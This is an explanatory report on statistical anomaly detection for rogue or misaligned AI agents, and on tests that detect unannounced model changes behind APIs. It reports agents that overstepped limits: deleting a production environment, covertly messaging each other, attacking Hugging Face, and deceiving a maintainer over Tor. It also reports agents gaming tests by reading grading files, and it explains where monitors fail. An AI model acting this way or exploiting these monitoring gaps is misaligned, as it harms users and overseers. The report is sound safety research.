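# Anomaly detection for rogue or misaligned AI systems, and what model documentation adds

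## What anomaly detection is and what it would have to catch

Anomaly detection is a family of statistical methods for finding cases that do not fit an established pattern. A program models normal behaviour from past records and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Banks have long used these methods to spot stolen credit cards, and network administrators use them to spot intruders. Researchers now apply them to AI systems, hoping to notice early when a system acts against the intentions of the people who built it or use it.

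Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". The main attraction of anomaly detection is that this definition doesn't describe the bad cases, because examples of failure are usually scarce and rarely cover every way in which things can go wrong. Normal cases are plentiful, so the detector models those and treats whatever does not fit as suspect.

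Anomaly detection suits AI systems because nobody has a complete list of the ways a capable one might misbehave. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists in cybersecurity and AI safety how to recognise an AI system operating outside human control. The three settled on anomaly detection as the most practical method, and one called it the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before. He also warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity. Other interviewees in the study said anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity, where hand-written signatures of known attacks have tended to work better than automated anomaly flags.

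### The four parts of a detector

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explained the basic idea of anomaly detection to the interviewer Daniel Filan using the example of a widget factory. Nobody at the factory can say exactly what a bad widget is, but the average widget is good. So the staff measure every widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements.

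An AI agent can take the widget's place. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. Suppose that one such agent normally makes five to ten tool calls per session. A detector for it needs four parts:

- The signal is whatever the detector measures, in this case the number of tool calls in a session.
- The baseline is the record or statistical model of normal behaviour. The operator takes a trusted set, meaning sessions in which they believe the agent behaved normally, and finds a mean of 7.5 calls with a standard deviation of 1.5.
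- The anomaly score is a number for how far a new session lies from the baseline. Counted in standard deviations, a session with 12 calls scores 3 and a session with 40 calls scores almost 22.
- The threshold is the score above which an alarm goes off. With a threshold of 4, that happens at 14 calls or more, and also at one call or none.

Ruff and colleagues give a general definition of an anomaly. Let p(x) be the probability density of an observation x under normal behaviour. An observation is an anomaly if p(x) is at or below some small threshold τ. A common score is −log p(x), which grows as x becomes less likely. If the number of tool calls per session followed a bell curve, this score would rank sessions in the same order as their distance from the mean.

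Any of the four parts can fail. A session with seven calls, one of which deletes a database, scores 0.33 and is not flagged, because the number of calls doesn't show what they did. Something close to this happened at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the whole production environment, and the service went down for 13 hours. According to Bollinger and colleagues, no standard security alarm went off. The agent had legitimate access, and there was no break-in or malicious code to detect.

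One remedy is a richer signal. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that records the system calls and network traffic of every process an agent starts, since an agent's own log contains only what the agent reports about itself. The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Its baseline is the average of the activations from harmless runs, and its score is how far each agent diverges from that average at each step. This detector has the same parts as the tool-call example, but its signal is far harder to obtain.

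If the trusted set used as the baseline contains misbehaviour, the detector will treat similar misbehaviour as normal, a problem that Ruff and colleagues call contamination. The baseline can also become outdated, because an agent that gets a new tool or a new kind of customer will behave differently even when nothing is wrong. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms, which are usually measured by the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm.

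### Sessions, versions and groups

The tool-call example is about whether a single session is normal. A session is often the right unit to examine, provided the baseline accounts for circumstances. In an example from Bollinger and colleagues, a data backup is routine during business hours but suspicious at three in the morning when it goes to an external server.

Other changes can be detected only across many sessions. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model had become oddly familiar in tone, and staff looked for verbal tics. They found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Because a single mention of a goblin is unremarkable, the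 increase shows up only when someone compares a model version with the previous one.

The same comparison might also pick up signs of a more serious problem, loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define this as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. They list gradual drift in a model's behaviour among seven possible indicators. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually if it emerges at all, so slow change between versions would be worth watching.

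A group of agents can be anomalous even if each member looks ordinary. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI let into its offices, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left their messages in the cache of a software repository, which took no more permission than installing a package. A monitor that counted each agent's visits to the repository might have detected little unusual, while a comparison across agents would have revealed that they were communicating. The example is imperfect because many of the individual transcripts would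 have alarmed anyone who read them.

### Rogue, misaligned and unusual

Rogue behaviour means actions by an AI system outside what its developer or user authorised, whatever the cause. An attacker may have hijacked the system, someone may have given it a bad instruction, or it may have an aim of its own. A misaligned system is one disposed to pursue ends that its developers or users did not intend, even if it behaves well for a long time. A hijacked agent can therefore go rogue without being misaligned.

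METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a more severe possibility, a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment at the time, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

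An AI system can be rogue or misaligned without being unusual. Filan and Xu describe an imaginary system that checks the date every day and will turn against people on day 50, after its training ended on day 40. It is misaligned from the start, but its outputs contain no anomaly until the day the harm occurs. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees concluded more generally that nobody can detect goals, only behaviour. Mechanistic anomaly detection is based on the hope that this is too pessimistic. It looks for unusual processes inside the model, even when the output is ordinary.

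Whether behaviour is unusual and whether it is harmful are therefore separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A coding agent fixes a bug in seven tool calls, and the fix works | Agents pass tests by cheating, often enough for cheating to be part of the normal record |
| **Unusual** | A new model version mentions goblins far more often than the old one | An agent sends data through an anonymity network while it tries to plant malicious code |

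Anomaly detection is most likely to catch behaviour that is both unusual and harmful, and it has worked in a real case. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff then found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. One agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and had created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. A month earlier, Bollinger and colleagues had written that there was no confirmed case of an AI conducting a rogue attack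 on its own.

However, the alarm was at best a partial success as an early warning. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and it was the maintainer who refused the malicious code. The agent's use of Tor set off the alarm, not its deception, so an agent that had lied to the maintainer over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

Anomaly detection has more difficulty with harmful behaviour that is common. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in its own capability tests METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. *AgentSpy* reports that among agent runs that passed all their tests, 7% involved reading the grading files and 18% included activity unrelated to the task. Reading a grading file does not prove that an agent cheated, but a team that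 built its trusted set from successful runs would have included those runs, and its detector would have learned to treat such reading as normal. METR believes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of its incidents, since no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. This is stronger support for examining the logs in general than for examining only their rare entries.

Alarms about unusual but harmless behaviour take up staff time, and people will learn to ignore the detector if there are too many. But these alarms can be useful. The goblins did little harm, but the search for their origin uncovered a reward that was shaping the model in a way nobody at OpenAI had intended.

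### Access, and how to score a detector

What a monitor can catch depends on how much of the system it can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an observer can send inputs and see the outputs, as any paying customer can. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, commonly the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). White-box access covers the whole model, including its activations and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Counting goblins requires only black-box access and many answers. The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* needs the activations, which companies that sell access to a closed model do not normally provide.

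Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two harmful sessions score 21.7 and 1.0, and three harmless ones score 3.0, 1.7 and 0.3. That makes six pairs of one harmful and one harmless session. The session at 21.7 scores higher in all three of its pairs and the session at 1.0 in only one, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. The AUROC does not depend on any threshold, and it does not measure how many alarms will be false when harmful sessions are rare.

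### What documentation might add

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which means access to information about how developers built, tested and deployed a system. The most familiar public form of this information is the model card, a structured document that describes a model's uses, tests, results and limits. A system card does the same for a deployed system built on a model. Casper and colleagues consider model cards much less informative than full documentation of training and testing, but both kinds of card can contain information directly relevant to a monitor. For example, METR took 21 of its 44 incidents from system cards published by the AI company Anthropic.

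The first question is whether departures from normal behaviour give a warning early and reliable enough to act on. The second is whether documentation can improve that warning, either by supplying a better baseline or by making an alarm easier to interpret. The goblin case suggests why it might. An outsider counting words in late 2025 would have found a sharp jump in mentions of goblins but no explanation for it. OpenAI connected the jump to the Nerdy personality only some months later, with GPT-5.4, when it found that the personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. A written record of what each personality's training rewarded would have given both the outsider and OpenAI a place to start looking for the cause.

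## From a score to an alarm: thresholds, rare events and time

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise alarms that are almost always false, because in practice nearly every session is harmless.

Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions, of which 10 are rogue. Its detector catches 90% of rogue sessions and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector therefore flags 9 of the 10 rogue sessions, along with about 10,000 of the 9,999,990 harmless ones. The precision, meaning the share of alarms that are real, is 9 in 10,009, or about 0.09%.

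The general formula is:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of sessions that are rogue, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. For half of the alarms to be real, F must be about as small as π. In the example, F is a thousand times larger than π.

If the scores of rogue and harmless sessions follow bell curves of the same width, a detector that catches 90% of rogue sessions at a 0.1% false-positive rate has an excellent AUROC of 0.999. The two average scores must lie about 4.4 standard deviations apart. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only about 22% of rogue sessions at that false-positive rate. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator could use because they would flag a large part of all harmless traffic.

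Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes this problem in computer security. It considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson found results for anomaly detectors in only one study, and their false-positive rates were at least ten times too high. Some signature-based detectors came close to the rate he required.

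Research on AI agents tends to hide the problem because its test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic would. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Of the detectors they tested themselves, one with an AUROC of 0.879 caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12 false alarms for every real one. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), one detector had a precision of at least 97% on test runs of which 87% were failures, but at a failure rate of 1% its precision would be 6%.

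### Adding a second check

A common response is to run a more careful check after the detector. Suppose a stronger model examines the 10,009 flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 8 real and 100 false alarms remain, which raises the precision to 7.5%. The operator can afford an expensive model because only one session in a thousand reaches it.

The calculation assumes that the detector and the second model make mistakes independently. The second model's 1% false-alarm rate has to hold for harmless sessions the detector has already flagged, which are unusual to begin with. A legitimate but unusual data migration, for example, could trigger both. If the second model wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless sessions but 30% of those the detector flagged, 3,000 false alarms remain and precision is below 0.3%. Abbasi and colleagues' detector had similarly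 uneven errors, flagging 12% of ordinary benign sessions but 39% of the harmless sessions in the test set's deliberately difficult group.

Misses can also add up when two detectors must agree. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a lightweight statistical monitor with a language model acting as judge. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted content had entered the agent's context. The monitor caught all of the corrupted-context cases. An operator who waits for both to agree would therefore miss most of these cases, while acting on either alarm would catch them but bring both sets of false alarms.

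### Choosing the threshold

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to start from the number of alarms that people can review. A team that can handle 500 false alarms per 10 million sessions needs a threshold that only 1 in 20,000 harmless sessions exceeds. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the detector from the example would then catch about 7 of the 10 rogue sessions instead of 9, but it would raise 9,500 fewer false alarms. Setting such a threshold requires a trusted set of well over 20,000 sessions, because a smaller set contains too few extreme cases to locate it.

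Computer security teams already lack the capacity to review all their alerts. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each. It also cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of security teams could not keep pace with their alerts, and reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The paper argues for adding AI to such teams and was sponsored by TandemTrace, but Lemon (2025) also found in the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* that false positives were the leading operational burden. At ten minutes each, the 10,000 alarms in the example would take one analyst about 208 working days, while the 108 that remain after the second check would take 18 hours.

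A monitor of AI agents can have a much lower alarm rate than this. AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a language-model monitor that reviewed tens of millions of OpenAI's internal coding sessions over about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest level. That is around seven alerts a day, which a small team can read, but the count does not show how many cases the monitor missed.

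The harm from missing a rogue session can justify a threshold that produces many false alarms. Reviewing an alarm is worthwhile if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm that a review would prevent, exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose that a review costs $10 and catching a rogue session prevents $1 million of damage. Reviewing all 10,009 alarms then costs about $100,000 and prevents $9 million of damage, despite a precision of 0.09%. So low precision alone doesn't make a detector useless. The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that reviewers stay attentive through more than 1,100 false alarms for each real one. Axelsson, drawing on studies of operators in power stations and factories, expected most people to lose faith in an alarm once about half of its warnings were false.

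Reviewing an agent is much less disruptive than shutting it down, so the two actions can have separate thresholds. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes reviewing an agent when its drift score exceeds a threshold and taking it out of service only when the score exceeds 1.5 times that threshold. The rule cleanly separated normal from drifting agents, but only in a simulation.

A threshold also has to match the unit the operator acts on, such as a single call or a whole episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector that reads a model's activations and scores each call separately. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. An operator might tolerate that if each flag sent one call to a reviewer, but not if it halted the agent.

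An operator also cannot safely copy a threshold from elsewhere, and has reason to check it again when the model or its tools change. Dubey set up a monitor on one language model and moved it to another that was doing the same tasks with the same tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing. After recalibration on the new model, the AUROC was 0.885. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names that one of their detectors had learned, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

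### Pooling many sessions

The methods so far score each session separately, so they miss some changes that affect every session only slightly. Suppose a new model version shifts a score by 0.1 standard deviations. A threshold that flags 0.1% of normal sessions would flag only 0.14% of the shifted ones.

An average over many sessions is far more sensitive, because the random variation partly cancels out. The average of n independent sessions varies by only 1/√n standard deviations, so a fixed shift stands out more and more as n grows. The number of sessions needed to detect a shift of d standard deviations is:

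n = (z_α + z_β)² / d²

The value z_α depends on the accepted rate of false alarms, and z_β on the accepted chance of missing a real shift. For a one-sided false-alarm rate of 0.001, z_α is 3.09. For a 90% chance of detecting the shift (90% power), z_β is 1.28. With d = 0.1, n is about 1,900 sessions. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many sessions.

The formula applies when the normal average is known exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from an equally large sample of old sessions, each sample needs about 3,800 sessions. Similar sessions, such as those from the same customer, carry less information than independent ones, so even more are needed.

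Pooling works well for detecting the goblins, which appeared slightly more often across a huge number of answers. It is useless for detecting the ten rogue sessions in 10 million, because even if each scored ten standard deviations above normal, together they would move the overall average by only 0.00001 standard deviations. An operator who worries about both widespread drift and rare severe acts has to run a separate test for each.

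### Adding up evidence over time

A pooled test needs a sample size fixed in advance, but a monitor of a live system doesn't know when a change will begin. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should therefore treat a deployed model as a continuing process and watch for the moment when its behaviour changes. The classical tool for this is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It works as follows:

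1. Start a running sum at zero.
2. Express each new score as standard deviations above the normal average, and subtract a small allowance k. A usual choice for k is half the shift that the operator wants to detect.
3. Add the result to the running sum. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

The sum after session t is S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), where z_t is the session's score and k is the allowance. The allowance makes the sum tend downwards while behaviour is normal. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies the method to radio signals, explains that without the reset to zero, a long normal period would build up a large negative sum that a real change would first have to cancel.

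In the following example k is 0.5 and h is 4, and the system changes after session 3.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

No single score reaches 2, but the sum passes 4 at session 9 and sets off the alarm. If the scores are normally distributed, these settings would produce a false alarm about once every 340 sessions and would take about eight sessions on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Raising h to 5 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer but delays detection by about two sessions.

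The delay matters most when failures are quick. Dubey's monitor applies CUSUM to the steps within an agent's run, using healthy runs as its trusted set. When at least nine steps remained after a failure began, its detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than a memoryless detector's. When three steps or fewer remained, its detection rate was only 9 points higher. In a set of agent runs from another project, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of their onset. On those runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of failures with a false-alarm budget of 5%.

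### When the baseline moves

Pooling and CUSUM both need a stable definition of normal behavior, but agents' behavior changes for legitimate reasons. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated agents that kept learning new facts from one another. A monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms about this ordinary learning, while one that recalculated its baseline from the latest 200 time points did not.

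But a moving baseline also adapts to harmful change. Helm and colleagues prove that after a lasting shift, such a monitor is more likely to raise an alarm only until the shift fills its window. After that, its alarm rate is the same as if there had been no shift. The result extends to CUSUM if its baseline also moves. Change that is slow enough may never noticeably raise the alarm rate.

Suppose the agent that normally makes 7.5 tool calls per session, with a standard deviation of 1.5, increases its average by 0.01 calls a day. If the baseline covers the previous 30 days, the agent's average is only about 0.1 standard deviations above it each day, but after a year it is 2.4 standard deviations above where it started. An operator who had kept the original baseline would see the whole change, but would still have to work out whether it was legitimate.

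*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) suggests comparing the agent with a fixed record of what its operator authorised. In its tests, an anomaly detector without such a record adapted to gradual changes in the agent's tools and context. A fixed statistical baseline helps less if the problem is present from the start. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined a decline that began at the first turn of a conversation, before the monitor had collected any normal behaviour for comparison. In one experiment with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best configuration detected 6.7% of later changes, hardly more than chance.

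### Early enough to matter

An early warning is an alarm that comes before the harm is done, so a system that detects rogue behaviour may still fail to give one. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*). OpenAI's monitor reviews coding sessions after they end, so it can help prevent a repeat of a harmful act but not the first occurrence.

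In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built a test of detection timing. They collected 127 patterns of security incidents and had language models write 9,429 traces of coding agents, some rogue and some harmless. For each rogue trace, they told the model the step at which the agent should depart from its assigned task. A separate model and human reviewers with security backgrounds then checked that step.

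Their main measure, the early intervention rate, is the share of detected rogue traces in which the first alarm comes at the departure step or up to three steps later. An alarm before the departure earns no credit, since the agent has not yet done anything wrong. The monitors received one step at a time, before the agent carried it out. On 108 rogue and 108 harmless traces built from incident patterns that played no part in developing the monitors, they performed as follows:

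| Monitor | Rogue traces detected | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 0.23 |
| Rules in 23 categories | 24% | 25% | 0.08 |
| Language-model judge | 95% | 6% | 0.89 |
| Text patterns, with unclear steps sent to the judge | 76% | 44% | 0.40 |

An alarm at a random step would score 0.24, so the text patterns did no better than chance on timing. On average they raised the alarm five steps before the agent did anything wrong. The combined monitor had the same fault because the patterns could raise an alarm without input from the judge. The judge timed its alarms best for destructive acts, attacks on the software supply chain and hijacked computing resources, with a rate of 1.00 for each. It was worst for agents that gave themselves extra permissions, at 0.72.

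The judge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 traces, where its early intervention rate was 0.59, its detection rate 62% and its false-positive rate 36%. Felicia and colleagues regard the smaller set as the fairer test, because the larger one reused the incident patterns from which they had developed the monitors. Still, the judge caught 85% of all rogue traces in time on the smaller set and only about 37% on the larger one. Even at its lower false-positive rate of 5.6%, it would raise 560,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions.

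The measure can also count an alarm as early when the harm is already done. If an agent departs from its task by deleting a database, an alarm two steps later still counts as early. With a window of one step instead of three, the judge's rate on the larger set falls from 0.59 to 0.34. All four monitors are targeted detectors, which work from rules or written criteria for bad behaviour, so *StepShield* does not test whether a detector that learns only what is normal could raise the alarm in time.

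## Detecting that a model has changed from its outputs alone

The monitors in *StepShield* could read every step an agent took. Most customers of an AI company see only the model's answers, because their software sends prompts and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). The company can change the model behind the API at any time. A customer can still use answers as a baseline, by collecting some now, collecting more later and testing whether the same model produced both.

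### Unannounced changes in 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, spent a few hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, including in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's admission that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in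 February.

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a third incident, in July. This time xAI blamed a software update that had revived outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

Anthropic's changes in the same year were accidental and much harder to see. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. From 5 August, one sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine adjustment on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's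 own evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints led the company to investigate. *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), a public incident log, lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Statisticians call the comparison of old and new answers a two-sample test. Let P be the distribution of answers from the reference model and Q the distribution from the API under test. The tester assumes that P = Q and rejects that assumption if the two samples differ by more than chance would explain. The reference can be the same API at an earlier date. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it can also be a copy that the tester runs.

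Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply this test to ordinary text. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Their statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

average matches within the old set + average matches within the new set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long. Two old answers match at 12 positions on average, as do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model had not changed, mixed pairs would match about as often as the others, and the statistic would be close to zero.

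To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the value, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value as high as 6, the tester concludes that the model has changed. This procedure, called a permutation test, fixes the false-positive rate at 5% without any assumption about how the answers vary.

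In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money. The test also caught fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time, even when the new examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that a tester does not have to guess which subject an update concerned.

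Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. The companies claimed that each endpoint served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published weights, and a few differed more than some other models would have.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the power of the same test against quantised versions of smaller models never reached 20% and was usually close to 5%. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would have 5% power if it raised alarms at random. The paper also reports large differences between copies of the same model running on different serving software, so an alarm need not mean that anyone swapped the model. A customer who uses the API's own earlier answers as the reference avoids this problem only until the provider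 updates its software.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for open-weight models that needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor draws many answers to the same prompt from a local copy of the genuine model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). The auditor then scores every answer, including the API's, by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens tend to fall. The API answer's rank is the fraction of local answers that it outscores, so an answer that scores higher than 97 of the 100 has a rank of 0.97.

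If the API serves the genuine model, its ranks over many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, for instance near the top, the API is serving something else. Zhu and colleagues found this test more powerful than the token-matching test, including at detecting a hidden system prompt that weakened a model's safeguards. It also works with everyday prompts, which a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise as a test. But it requires a local copy of the model and its probabilities, so nobody outside the company could use it on a closed model such as Claude.

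### Tracking the probabilities

Some APIs return each token with the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates for that position. This is called grey-box access, and it makes monitoring far cheaper because each token comes with several precise numbers.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The returned log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because the server processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several queries, takes the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages, and applies a permutation test.

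In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, log-probability tracking had an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the matching-token test. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking and $146 with the matching-token test. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities.

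Frequent checks bring back the problem of false alarms. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months with a far stricter threshold, flagging a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable.

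### Border Input Tracking

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking, relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The temperature setting, T, controls how strongly sampling favours the highest score. If the logits of the two leading tokens differ by g, the odds between them are e^(g/T) to 1. When their logits are equal, the two tokens are equally likely at any temperature above zero.

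Now suppose that an update raises one of the two tied logits by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token would appear 50.25% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting the difference would take about 760,000 queries, by the sample-size formula for pooled sessions with the same error rates. At a temperature of 0.001, the token would appear 99.995% of the time, and a handful of queries would be enough. A prompt with a clear favourite would not reveal the update at that temperature, because the model would almost always output the same token before and after it.

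Chauvin and colleagues prove this in general using a signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how easily the best possible test could detect a small change. With two tokens in contention, their formula reduces to:

SNR² = p(1 − p)d² / T²

Here p is the probability of one of the tokens, and d is how fast the update changes the gap between the two logits. When the logits are tied, p stays at 0.5, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. If they differ at all, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero.

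Exact ties should almost never happen in theory. In practice computers round the logits, and the small fluctuations between identical requests can put either of two close tokens on top. So even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the highest score, some prompts produce two different answers. The method uses them as follows:

1. Send a very short prompt, usually one token long, three times at temperature zero and note the first token of each answer.
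2. If the three tokens are not all the same, keep the prompt as a border input. Repeat with other prompts until there are enough, usually five.
3. Send each border input 50 times and record which first tokens appear and how often. This record is the baseline.
4. At each later check, send each border input three more times at temperature zero.
5. Compare the new tokens with the baseline. In the simplest version, a token that appears in one record but not in the other counts as a change.

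If two tokens were tied and an update leaves only one of them, the simple version misses the change only when every reference sample was the surviving token. With n reference samples, this has probability at most 2^(−n), or about one in a thousand for n = 10.

False alarms are a bigger difficulty, because each later check draws so few samples. When two tokens are equally likely, three draws all give the same token a quarter of the time. With five border inputs, the simple rule would therefore raise a false alarm in 76% of checks on an unchanged model. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the shift in token frequencies from the baseline over the five prompts, which gives a score with an adjustable threshold.

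On altered versions of nine small open-weight models, this score had an AUROC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.2 a year. The next-best black-box method at that cost, a version of the matching-token test, reached 0.61, and raising that to 0.88 cost $67 a year. Border Input Tracking still had an AUROC of 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

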